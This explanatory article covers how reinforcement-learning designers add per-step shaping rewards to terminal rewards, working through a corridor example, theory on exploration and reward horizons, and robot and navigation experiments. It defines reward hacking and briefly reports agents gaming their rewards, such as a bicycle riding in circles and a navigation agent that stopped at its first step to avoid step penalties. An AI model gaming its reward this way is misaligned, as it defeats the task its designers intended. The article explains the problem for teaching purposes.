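# Combining terminal rewards with per-step shaping rewards in reinforcement learning: training speed and misspecified objectives

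## What are terminal rewards and shaping rewards, and how are they added together?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer decides how to compute it. In many tasks the designer cares only about the outcome, such as whether a robot reached the door, so the natural choice is a terminal reward, given once at the end. Agents tend to learn slowly from a terminal reward alone, so designers often add shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards along the way for apparent progress. These usually speed up training, but they also change which behavior gets the most total reward, so an agent trained on the sum can end up collecting shaping rewards and neglecting the task.

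### States, actions and returns

A corridor of 21 cells illustrates the basic terms. The agent starts at the left end, and the goal is at the right end, 20 steps away. The state is the agent's current cell. In every state the agent has two actions, left and right, which move it one cell in that direction, except that going left at the start leaves it in place. An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An untrained agent might choose at random, while the best policy is to go right in every state.

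What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less. If an episode lasts n steps and the rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. In the corridor γ is 0.99. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects its only reward on step 20, so its return is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.826. An agent that takes one step back along the way needs 22 steps and gets 0.99²¹, about 0.810. That small difference is the only incentive to hurry.

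In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) uses a similar but shorter grid to show the effect of extreme values of γ. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent has a reason to go right only when it is already next to the goal. With γ = 1, a late reward is worth as much as an early one. In the middle of the grid, going left is then as good as going right, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards and collect the same reward.

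The value of a state is the agent's expected return from there when it follows a given policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, the cell next to the goal has a value of 1, the cell before it 0.99, and so on back to 0.826 at the start. At the start, going right has a Q-value of 0.826 and going left 0.818, because going left wastes a step. An agent that knew the exact Q-values would only have to pick the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

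Many learning algorithms estimate values or Q-values. Some wait for the episode to end and use the return that the agent actually got. Others bootstrap, which means that after each step they move the estimate for the state the agent just left toward the reward it received plus γ times the current estimate for the state it entered. For example, if the estimate for the cell next to the goal is already 1, a step into that cell pulls the estimate for the previous cell toward 0.99, whatever happens in the rest of the episode. However, a bootstrapping algorithm learns from its own estimates, which may be worthless early in training.

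### Sparse, dense and minimum-time rewards

The reward of 1 at the end of the corridor is a terminal reward. The agent gets it only when the episode ends, and only for success. It is also sparse, meaning that it rarely distinguishes between steps. Every step short of the goal earns a reward of 0, whether it led toward the goal or away from it. A dense reward distinguishes between steps at most points in the episode.

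A sparse reward isn't necessarily terminal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three rewards for a simulated two-joint robot arm whose fingertip has to reach a target. The "contact" reward is 1 for every step on which the fingertip is inside the target and 0 otherwise, in episodes of 1,000 steps. This reward is sparse, but an arm that reaches the target early can receive it hundreds of times. The dense reward is also 1 inside the target, but everywhere else it is the negative of the distance between fingertip and target.

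The remaining reward is the minimum-time reward, which is −1 at every step until the fingertip reaches the target and comes nearly to rest, ending the episode. Like a dense reward, it is nonzero at every step, but it never varies, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Only the return distinguishes a fast attempt from a slow one, so Vasan and colleagues treat the minimum-time reward as an extreme form of sparse reward. It needs no discounting because each extra step already lowers the return. With γ = 1, a direct walk down the corridor would earn −20, and a walk with one step back would earn −22.

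Time limits need care because an agent that loses a point per step might do best by failing quickly. Vasan and colleagues therefore let the episode continue after a timeout. They move the arm to a new starting position, subtract a penalty for the time the reset takes, and continue subtracting a point per step. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

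Designers also combine a terminal reward with a per-step penalty. In *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) give the example of a grid where the agent gets +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any other cell.

### The combined reward

A shaping reward is an extra reward at each step that guides learning and is not itself the task. The usual way to combine it with the task reward is to add the two:

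R' = R + λF

R is the task reward, which in the corridor is the 1 at the goal. F is the shaping reward, and the weight λ sets how much F counts. F can depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters. Klassen (2016) explains the idea behind the sum in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The agent trains on a copy of the problem that has the same states, actions and consequences but uses R + F as its reward. The designer then uses the resulting policy on the original problem. Whether a policy that is good for the copy is also good for the original depends on F.

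The slides leave out the weight, which is the same as setting λ to 1. Other papers state the weight and often use several. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), which studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, adds a weighted sum of environmental features to a sparse reward and calls this the most common way of shaping. The robot-arm reward in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022) weights success by 150, distance penalties by 5 and a penalty for wasteful movement by 0.01. The weight can also change during training. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), it shrinks toward zero so that the final policy is optimized mainly for the sparse reward.

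The learning algorithm usually receives R' as a single number, with no indication of which part comes from the task. This makes it easy to choose the wrong λ. Suppose that F is 1 for each step to the right in the corridor and λ is 0.1. Each shaping reward is then a tenth of the goal reward, but the agent collects it 20 times on a direct walk. The discounted shaping total is about 1.82, more than twice the discounted goal reward of 0.826. The two contributions would be equal at a λ of about 0.045.

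Authors disagree somewhat about what "shaping" covers. *ARMS* (2026), on automatic shaping for groups of agents, uses the term for both adding to the task reward and replacing it entirely. Ibrahim and colleagues reserve it for changes that leave the best policy unchanged. Designers regularly use it more broadly, for rewards that come with no such guarantee, and *ARMS* warns that shaping may change the policy the agent learns.

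### Common shaping rewards

Most shaping rewards for navigation and reaching tasks are based on a measure of distance to the goal. Here, d(s) is the distance from state s to the goal, and s' is the next state. In the corridor, d is the number of steps left to the goal. The table gives F for a single step from the cell 11 steps from the goal, when the agent has not yet visited a subgoal at the halfway cell.

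| Shaping reward | Formula for F | Step right | Step left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for distance | −d(s') | −10 | −12 |
| Bonus for steps toward the goal | max(0, d(s) − d(s')) | 1 | 0 |
| Change in distance | d(s) − d(s') | 1 | −1 |
| Subgoal bonus | b on first reaching a subgoal, otherwise 0 | b | 0 |

Rewards for robot arms often include a penalty for distance, as the dense reward of Vasan and colleagues does. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* squares the distance and applies the penalty twice, once to the distance between each object and its target position and once to the distance between the arm's tip and the objects. The second penalty is included because the arm must get near an object to move it. In either version, the agent is penalized for every time step it spends away from the goal position, so it has some incentive to finish quickly,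 as it does with a minimum-time reward.

A shaping reward can give a bonus for steps toward the goal without penalizing steps away from it. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) uses such a bonus to speed up early training, alongside a sparse reward for reaching a waypoint. The bonus grows with the robot's speed toward the waypoint, up to a cap, and is zero for movement in any other direction. A bonus of the same form led a bicycle to ride in circles in a 1998 experiment.

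A reward based on change in distance, by contrast, penalizes a step away from the goal as much as it rewards a step toward it. It is closely related to potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) uses it for robot navigation, together with a terminal reward and a small constant penalty per step. The paper uses geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest route the robot could take. Straight-line distance would reward the robot for moving up to a wall with the goal behind it. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021), a survey of agents that act on language and images, describes several systems with the same structure. The agent gets a terminal reward for answering a question correctly, or for stopping within a set radius of its target, and a shaping reward that is positive when it moves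 closer and negative otherwise.

Subgoal bonuses suit tasks where progress comes in distinct stages and distance is a poor measure of it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* uses a cooking game in which two agents share a reward only when one of them delivers a dish. Each agent also earns individual bonuses for actions such as cooking ingredients, washing dishes and dealing with hazards.

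A designer who rewards subgoals has to decide whether to reward the agent again for reaching the same one twice. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that finds its way through street-level photographs and can earn early rewards as it nears its destination. It gets each of these only once per location, and only if it is getting closer to the goal. These restrictions are meant to stop the agent from circling the goal to collect early rewards. Giving each reward only once also makes the reward depend on what the agent did earlier, so the state must include a record of the subgoals already reached if it is to determine the reward. Klassen describes this kind of enlarged state in a grid where the agent must pick up numbered flags in order.

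### Why designers use both

The terminal reward defines the task, and the shaping reward adds the designer's guidance on how to do it. Vasan and colleagues hold that a reward should specify only what the agent is to achieve. Designers who use shaping deliberately depart from that principle to save training time. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) points out that a suitable sparse reward may be easy to write down but impractical to learn from. Where success means getting close enough to a goal, the designer already has a distance measurement and can use it for shaping without knowing anything more about the task.

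*Success Weighted by Completion Time* gives another reason, based on step penalties. An agent that can end the episode itself but cannot yet find the goal does best by stopping at once, because that ends the penalties. Rewards for progress give it an incentive to continue until it discovers the large reward at the end.

Distance covered is still only a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the intended goal. The task reward may be a proxy too. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in many practical tasks the available reward is an imperfect stand-in for the objective. A reward is misspecified if its best policy is not the behaviour the designer intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a reward is misspecified if it does not preserve the ranking given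 by the true objective, so a reward can be misspecified even when its best policy is the right one.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on the reward it was given but does badly at the intended task; *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it similarly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug in its environment, though the boundary is fuzzy. Most problems with shaping rewards are cases of flawed rewards, because the environment works as intended and the agent does what R' rewards.

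## Why is learning from a terminal reward alone slow?

Learning from a terminal reward alone is slow for two reasons. The agent has to reach the goal by chance before it receives any reward (the exploration problem). It then has to work out which of its many actions led to the reward (the credit assignment problem). Shaping rewards can help with both.

### Reaching the goal by chance

Suppose an agent enters the corridor with all its Q-values at zero. It always picks the action with the highest Q-value, breaks ties at random, and has no time limit. Until the first success every reward is 0, so every update leaves the Q-values at zero and the agent keeps moving left or right with equal probability. Whitehead (1991) analyzed Q-learning using the observation that the agent's search is a random walk until it first solves the task.

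To find the average length of the walk, number the cells from 0 to 20 and let tᵢ be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from cell i to cell i + 1. At the start, half of its moves succeed and half leave it in place, so t₀ = 2. In any later cell, a move to the left puts it one cell back, and it has to regain that cell before it can try again:

tᵢ = 1 + ½(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)

This simplifies to tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + 2. The averages are therefore 2, 4, 6, ..., 40, which add up to 20 × 21 = 420 steps.

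Now change one rule, so that every wrong move sends the agent back to the start. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps from the start until the agent first reaches cell n. To reach cell n + 1, it has to get to cell n and take one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to begin again:

Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ + 1 + ½Eₙ₊₁

This gives Eₙ₊₁ = 2Eₙ + 2. Since E₀ = 0, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For the goal, that is 2²¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million steps.

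The two corridors have the same cells, reward and 20-step solution, and differ only in how likely the agent is to reach the goal by chance. A tight time limit can also make this less likely. If episodes in the original corridor last only 20 steps, the agent has to go right at every step, which happens in about one episode in a million.

The search can be very long even without resets. Whitehead showed that search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space whenever a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than toward it. If 55% of random moves in the corridor went left, the first success would take about 2,800 steps on average. Doubling the corridor's length would raise this to about 168,000 steps, or 60 times as many, whereas with even odds it would multiply the time by only about four. Whitehead thought that many interesting tasks have unfavorable odds. A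 robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will mostly make useless moves or undo its own progress.

### Passing the reward back

Reaching the goal once teaches the agent surprisingly little. After each step, one-step Q-learning changes the Q-value of the latest state and action only:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a')]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. In the first successful episode, this rule changes only the Q-value for going right in cell 19, because at every earlier step the reward and all the Q-values in the next cell were 0. In the second successful episode, the step from cell 18 leads to a cell with a positive Q-value, so the Q-value for going right in cell 18 rises too. Each direct run to the goal extends the positive Q-values back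 by one cell, so they reach the start on the 20th success.

Even then, the Q-value at the start may be tiny. It is 0.826 if α is 1, but if α is 0.1, it takes nearly 200 direct runs to get halfway to that value. An agent that stores its Q-values in a table can act on a tiny difference between them, but if it approximates them with a neural network, the approximation errors may hide that difference.

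The agent must keep exploring while the reward propagates back through the corridor. In the second episode, only cell 19 has a useful Q-value, and the agent wanders for an average of 380 steps before reaching it. In the third episode, it wanders for an average of 342. All 20 episodes together take about 3,270 steps. An agent that learned the right move in every cell from its first success would need only the 420 steps of the first episode. In the corridor with resets, the corresponding totals are 4.2 million and 2.1 million steps. Slow credit assignment multiplies the training time by nearly eight in the original corridor but only by two in the corridor with resets, where finding the goal is the main problem.

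Algorithms that wait for the end of the episode and use the actual return don't have to pass the reward back one cell at a time, but they credit every move the agent made. On average, half of the 420 moves before the first success go left, so the agent needs many episodes to find out which moves helped.

### Rare rewards and late rewards

The corridor's reward is both rare and late, so it is hard to tell which property matters more. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) separate the two with three small tasks in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. In each task, the agent chooses among A actions at each of T steps, and actions have no random effects.

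In the first task, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, so an algorithm may have to try almost all of the Aᵀ possible sequences. The second task is easy because every correct action immediately earns a reward of 1. The third task has the same rewards as the second but gives them all at the end of the episode. By the paper's measure of difficulty, it is just as easy. If the agent acts at random after its first move, its final reward is higher on average when that move was correct. So an agent can learn quickly from a late reward if partial success earns part of it, but a reward for reaching the goal is both late and all or nothing.

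Vastola and Rajan (2026) come to a similar conclusion from a different model in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. Their agent chooses a sequence of velocities to end up at a target. Most of its reward depends on how close its final position is to the target, and the reward falls off steeply outside a small region. If the agent's typical endpoint starts near the target, its error shrinks quickly. If not, the learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance. By their formula, an agent that starts six target widths away needs almost 9,000 times as long as one that starts four widths away, where the width includes the spread of the agent's random exploration. The learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it does not depend on the number of time steps.

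The late reward had a milder effect in this model. The agent first learned to hit the target by any route, then straightened its path to save effort. But credit assignment is probably harder in practice than in this model, because the model follows only the average update. This leaves out the random variation between episodes, which is much of what makes it hard to tell which action earned a late reward.

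### What a per-step reward changes

Suppose the agent in the original corridor also gets a shaping reward equal to the decrease in its distance to the goal. In each new cell it still has to guess which way to go. If it goes right, it moves on after one step. If it goes left, the reward of −1 makes the Q-value for left negative, so it comes back and goes right, which takes three steps in total. Each cell therefore takes two steps on average, and the agent reaches the goal after about 40 steps instead of 420.

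The speedup is much larger in the corridor with resets. A wrong guess there still sends the agent to the start, but it has learned the way back to that cell and makes each mistake only once. The first success takes about 126 steps on average instead of 2.1 million. Credit assignment no longer slows learning in either corridor, because the agent prefers right in every cell by the end of the first episode.

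Whitehead proved a similar result for an agent with an outside critic who rewards good moves and penalizes bad ones as they happen. The search time is at most proportional to the number of states, even if the critic comments only occasionally. If the agent can also undo a bad move immediately, the search time depends only on the length of the solution.

A per-step reward can help even when it contains no information about direction. If every step earns the minimum-time reward of −1 and all Q-values start at zero, the value of each action the agent tries falls below zero. Untried actions then have higher values, so the agent avoids repeating itself. Koenig and Simmons prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalizing each action is enough to make Q-learning tractable on goal-reaching tasks. In *Designing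 Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) cite an earlier analysis by Koenig and Simmons, in which the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For both corridors, with 21 cells and two actions, that product is 882, up to a constant factor.

The effect depends on initial Q-values that are too high. If they started far below the true values, the agent would have no reason to prefer actions it hadn't tried. Koenig and Simmons also show that changing the initial values can have the same effect as the penalty, which is closely related to potential-based shaping.

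### The reward horizon

The corridor example can be worked out by hand, but a general theory of why shaping speeds up learning is harder to find. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that policy invariance theorems show that a shaping reward is safe but don't show that it helps, and describes the existing analyses of its benefits as partial.

One of the earliest analyses is Laud and DeJong's *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003). It explains shaping through the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions an agent has to make before it gets accurate feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state the best policy visits, an agent can pick the right action by looking only at the next H rewards. The definition also requires that the returns not be too noisy relative to the difference between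 the best plan and the alternatives, since the agent would then need too many tries to tell them apart.

With a terminal reward alone, the corridor has a reward horizon of 20, because a plan from the starting cell must be at least 20 steps long to earn anything. A subgoal bonus at every fifth cell cuts the horizon to 5, and a reward for the change in distance to the goal cuts it to 1.

Laud and DeJong's other main concept is the critical region. In its ideal form, it consists of the states the agent can reach by following the best policy from the start. This region can be much smaller than the whole state space, and the agent can behave well without knowing what to do outside it. For example, a shortest route between opposite corners of a 100 × 100 grid passes through only 199 of the 10,000 cells if every move goes in the intended direction.

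They then construct an algorithm that uses both ideas. When the agent is in a state where it doesn't yet know the best action, it tries every plan of length H equally often and keeps the first action of the plan that did best. Then it moves on to the next unknown state on its route. It stops after enough episodes in a row without meeting an unknown state.

The number of episodes grows exponentially with the reward horizon and slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region. It does not depend on the total number of states, but it increases if parts of the critical region are hard to reach. The exponential growth comes from the number of plans. At the start of the corridor, there are two plans of length 1, 32 of length 5, and about a million (2²⁰) of length 20.

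This is an upper bound for an algorithm designed around the reward horizon, so Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to cover as much distance as possible in about 30 actions. In some runs they gave it a shaping reward from their earlier work after every action, and in others they gave it the average of those rewards every five or 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 meters after 1,400 episodes with a shaping reward at every action, 2,700 with one every five actions, 4,500 with one every 15, and 7,000 with none. Delay probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because they gave the average and not the sum, so longer intervals also meant less shaping reward in total.

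Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the horizon more finely on a 100 × 100 grid where moves sometimes went astray. Training took longer as the horizon increased from 1 to 198, and at 198 shaping made almost no difference. But the increase was far from exponential. Q-learning converged within about 30 million actions at every horizon, far fewer than the number of possible plans of length 198. One likely reason is that the task itself penalized each step by 1, which already steers an agent away from actions it has tried.

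The effective horizon, introduced by Laidlaw and colleagues, addresses part of this discrepancy. It is roughly the number of steps ahead an agent has to search exhaustively if it estimates later rewards by acting at random. Random play can pick up rewards well beyond the search depth, so the effective horizon can be short even when rewards come late.

The measure was tested on 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid tasks, using PPO and DQN, two common algorithms that use neural networks. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time from shaping was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, which is closer to the reward horizon because it ignores everything after a fixed number of steps, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. Each measure did better on one of the algorithms, so neither is clearly the correct theory.

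### Ruling out parts of the state space

Shaping can also steer the agent away from states that aren't worth exploring. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this using UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of that count. The bonuses keep the estimated values at least as high as the true ones, so the agent doesn't give up on a good action after a few unlucky outcomes. But without prior knowledge, the algorithm has to make the bonuses large enough for the highest return that any state could offer, so it explores nearly everywhere.

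Gupta and colleagues give the algorithm a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of V\*(s), the value of each state under the best policy. They assume that for some number β of at least 1,

V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state s.

The estimate Ṽ(s) can be too low by at most a factor of β, so βṼ(s) is an upper bound on the true value. The algorithm scales the bonuses to this bound instead of to the length of the episode, so they can start smaller and matter for less time. It also caps its own value estimates at the bound.

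The cap lets the agent discard actions. If an action's reward plus the cap on the next state's value is less than V\*(s), the action can't be the best one. After enough tries, the algorithm's estimate for that action drops below V\*(s), while its estimate for the best action stays at or above V\*(s), so the agent stops choosing the bad action. The agent also stops visiting states it could reach only through such actions. The remaining states are called the effective state space.

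In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is on the right. Without shaping, UCBVI explores both halves. With shaping, β times the estimate Ṽ sets a ceiling on each cell's value. Suppose the starting cell has a true value of 10 and β is 1.5. If Ṽ is 4 for the first cell on the left, the ceiling there is 6, which is below 10, so the agent can rule out the entire left half without searching it. If Ṽ is 8, the ceiling is 12 and the agent has to explore there. A less accurate estimate needs a larger β and therefore rules out less.

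The main result is a bound on regret, the total return the agent misses during training compared with the best policy. The bound's leading term grows with the square root of the product of the number of episodes and the size of the effective state space, rather than the full one. Halving the effective state space, as in the maze, therefore roughly halves the number of episodes the agent needs to reach a given average regret.

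Simulations in small mazes fit this account. Shaping helped much more in a double corridor, where half the cells were irrelevant, than in a single corridor with nothing to rule out. The cap usually contributed more than the scaled bonuses. These conditions were favorable because the researchers made Ṽ by multiplying the true values by random factors, and a designer who needs to train an agent wouldn't know the true values.

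This algorithm differs from training on the combined reward R + λF because the shaping acts through bonuses that fade as the agent gains experience. The cap stays, but it can't exclude the best policy as long as the assumption about β holds, so the agent ends up optimizing the task reward. The analysis therefore shows how the information in a shaping reward can reduce the exploration needed, but it doesn't show that adding that information as a permanent reward would help as much or be safe.

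### Clearer choices and shorter planning

Even an agent that has explored everything must choose between actions using imperfect Q-value estimates. The action gap is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. At the start of the corridor, it is only 0.008, so an error of slightly more than 1% in one Q-value can make the agent choose the worse action. Adding the change in distance to the reward with a weight of 1 raises the gap there to about 0.19.

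Sowerby and colleagues searched for rewards that produce large action gaps and also work with a low discount factor, so that the agent can choose well without looking far ahead. In a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, the smallest action gap was 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step. Q-learning learned much faster with the penalty.

Their results for denser rewards were mixed. The agent learned more slowly with equal rewards at 19 subgoals than with only a goal reward and a step penalty, but it learned faster when the subgoal rewards increased toward the goal. Giving a different reward in every state worked very well when they optimized the rewards for fast learning, and badly when they chose rewards with an action gap near zero. Learning speed evidently depends less on how often the agent receives a reward than on how clearly the rewards distinguish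 the best action from the others.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, go further and actually lower the discount factor during training. They argue that an agent with a shaping reward may still learn slowly if it keeps trying to account for rewards far in the future. Their method uses a guess h(s) at the value of each state and a mixing coefficient μ between 0 and 1. The agent trains with

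reward R + (1 − μ)γh(s') and discount factor μγ.

With γ at 0.99, rewards matter over a horizon of about 100 steps. Setting μ to 0.5 shortens the horizon to about two steps, and h stands in for the rewards beyond it. This introduces bias, because the agent now partly maximizes the guess h instead of the real return. The method therefore raises μ toward 1 during training, which restores the original task.

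The guess doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. Cheng and colleagues tried two guesses in a chain of ten states where the best policy always goes right. One was each state's value under a short-sighted policy, and the other was its value under random moves. Random moves earned less than the short-sighted policy from the starting state, but their values increased in the same direction as the true ones. With μ at 0.5, the agent found the best policy using the values from random moves but failed using those from the short-sighted policy.

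## How much training time does shaping save, and how good is the result?

The time that shaping saves depends largely on how often an untrained agent succeeds by chance. If chance successes are very rare, an agent with only a terminal reward may learn nothing, however long it trains. If they are fairly common, shaping saves some time, and the final policy is often equally good with or without it. In a few experiments, shaping gave worse results, sometimes because it penalized behavior that the task required.

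Returns under different rewards can't be compared directly, so comparing the final policies fairly means scoring them on the task itself, for example by how often or how quickly they reach the goal.

### Three rewards for one robot arm

Vasan and colleagues trained their simulated two-joint arm with each of the three rewards described earlier: the dense reward based on distance, the contact reward and the minimum-time reward. The task had an easy version and a hard version with a smaller target. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous movements that encourages the agent to vary its actions, and ran it 30 times per reward with the same settings.

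The arm learned fastest with the dense reward and somewhat more slowly with the contact reward. With the minimum-time reward, it learned slowest and its progress varied most. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target in about a third of the time the dense-reward policies took on the easy version, and about half the time on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target for longer. Even when Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the dense reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well as the others on the easy version and better on the hard one.

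The arm's slowness under the dense reward is more likely to come from the rules for ending an episode than from the reward itself. Episodes with the dense reward always last 1,000 steps, while minimum-time episodes end as soon as the arm comes nearly to rest in the target. An arm that needs 50 steps to get there would spend the other 950 steps of a dense-reward episode holding still. Under the minimum-time rules, it could make about 20 attempts in the same 1,000 steps, so it gets far more practice at reaching. The dense reward itself doesn't obviously encourage the arm to be slow. Each step of delay replaces a reward of 1 with a small penalty, which lowers the total reward by slightly more than the one point lost under the minimum-time reward.

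Comparing the contact reward with the dense reward is a cleaner test of density because both use 1,000-step episodes. When scored by the contact reward, the policies trained on it did as well as the dense-reward policies or slightly better, and both did worse than the minimum-time policies. So with equal episode lengths, the distance term sped up learning but had little effect on the final result. Much of the minimum-time reward's advantage may come from how its episodes end.

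The advantage was also smaller when Vasan and colleagues repeated the comparison on two real robot arms. The dense reward grew as the target filled more of the camera image and moved toward the image's center. The minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the dense-reward policies, though they again stayed on the target longer.

### Counting chance successes

To predict when a minimum-time reward will work, Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent, acting at random, hit the target within 20,000 steps. The count depended heavily on the time limit after which they reset the agent. A short limit cuts off attempts that might have succeeded, and a long one can leave the agent stuck in an unhelpful position. In simulated reaching tasks and a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, agents learned better with time limits that produced more chance hits.

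Their rule of thumb is that 10 successes per 20,000 steps are enough. SAC learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate about one batch in eight includes a success. In the corridor from the previous sections, a random walk reaches the goal every 420 steps on average, or about 48 times in 20,000 steps, which is well above the threshold. The corridor with resets is far below it, with one success every 2.1 million steps.

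Vasan and colleagues then used the rule to choose time limits for four real robots, two arms and two small mobile robots, which had to approach a target using camera images. For one of the arms, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits, while a limit of 30 seconds gave 8. Counting hits takes at most about 35 minutes of robot time, so it is a quick test to run before training. All four robots learned from scratch with a reward of −1 per step, in five runs each. The paper's summary gives a training time of two to three hours, but its figures for the individual robots range from 1.1 to 4.4 hours, not counting resets and battery charging.

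These robots all met the threshold, but *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm that fell far below it. The target was only 1 cm wide in a large workspace, and random movements took an average of 2 million steps to hit it for the first time. That is a thousandth of the rate the rule calls for. The arm never learned the task from a sparse reward, but it did learn from a dense reward and from an intermediate "semi-sparse" one. Of these two, the dense reward was faster and produced the more precise final policy, which reached the target in about 96% of attempts.

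The same pattern appears outside robotics. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains video-generating models to solve puzzles. A reward for success alone was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often. It helped little with Sokoban and FlowFree, which the model almost never solved at first. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and if they all fail, a success-only reward can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Partial credit for partly correct solutions gave the model something to learn from.

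### Navigation

Some of the largest measured benefits come from agents that navigate by sight. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied three tasks in *GRIDTOPIX*: an agent walks to given coordinates in an unfamiliar building, two agents carry a piece of furniture to a marked place, and three football players try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper.

Their shaped reward has three parts:

reward = success + progress + per-step term

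The success reward comes at the end of the episode. In the first two tasks, the progress reward is the decrease in distance to the goal. In football, the team gets a progress reward of 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each of three zones closer to the goal, compared with 1 for scoring. The per-step term covers anything that doesn't depend on the goal, such as a step penalty. The terminal version leaves out only the progress reward.

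The navigation agent trained for 50 million steps and the football players for 8 million, both with versions of PPO. The furniture movers trained for 500,000 episodes with A3C, an older algorithm. The table gives the results for agents that learned from images and agents that received exact information, such as a map of the walls and the goal.

| Task | Images, terminal | Images, shaped | Exact information, terminal | Exact information, shaped |
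| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation (success) | 0.2% | 79.0% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Furniture (success) | 0.8% | 58.4% | 56% | 76.3% |
| Football (average score) | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The agents that learned from images had almost no success without the progress reward. With it, the navigation agent succeeded in 60.5% of episodes after a tenth of the training. The agent trained without it still succeeded in only 0.2% at the end, although Jain and colleagues tried 15 configurations and reported the best. That agent had learned to stop at its first step, which minimized its step penalties. Because it never caught up, the experiment provides no measure of how many times faster shaping made the training.

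When agents receive exact information instead of images, the gap almost disappears for navigation and football but remains large for furniture moving. These agents trained until they had nearly stopped improving, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from images. Still, the terminal reward was enough for learning to navigate once the agent no longer had to interpret images. Jain and colleagues think the difficulty is learning to see and plan at the same time, because the plan has to keep adapting as the agent's vision changes.

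The researchers avoided the progress reward by first training an agent with exact information and a terminal reward, then training an agent that sees images to imitate it. The imitator reached the navigation goal in 81.8% of episodes, slightly more than the agent trained on images with the shaped reward. The method worked about as well as shaping in football, with a score of 0.63, but much worse than shaping for moving furniture, with a 24.6% success rate. It also needs a simplified copy of the environment in which every move matches a move in the original.

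More recent navigation studies report smaller benefits. In *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025), a conventional planner draws a route and a learned policy steers the robot along it. The shaping reward is a bonus of 0.3 for checkpoints on the route. The researchers trained one policy with the bonus and one without, keeping everything else the same. The bonus raised the success rate from 61.5% to 83.6% and cut the average time to the goal from 79.6 to 72.0 seconds.

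The robot collided about as often with the bonus (12.3% of episodes) as without it (13.0%). The improvement therefore came almost entirely from a drop in episodes that ended in neither success nor a collision, from 25.5% to 4.1%. The robot presumably ran out of time in most of these. Each condition had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

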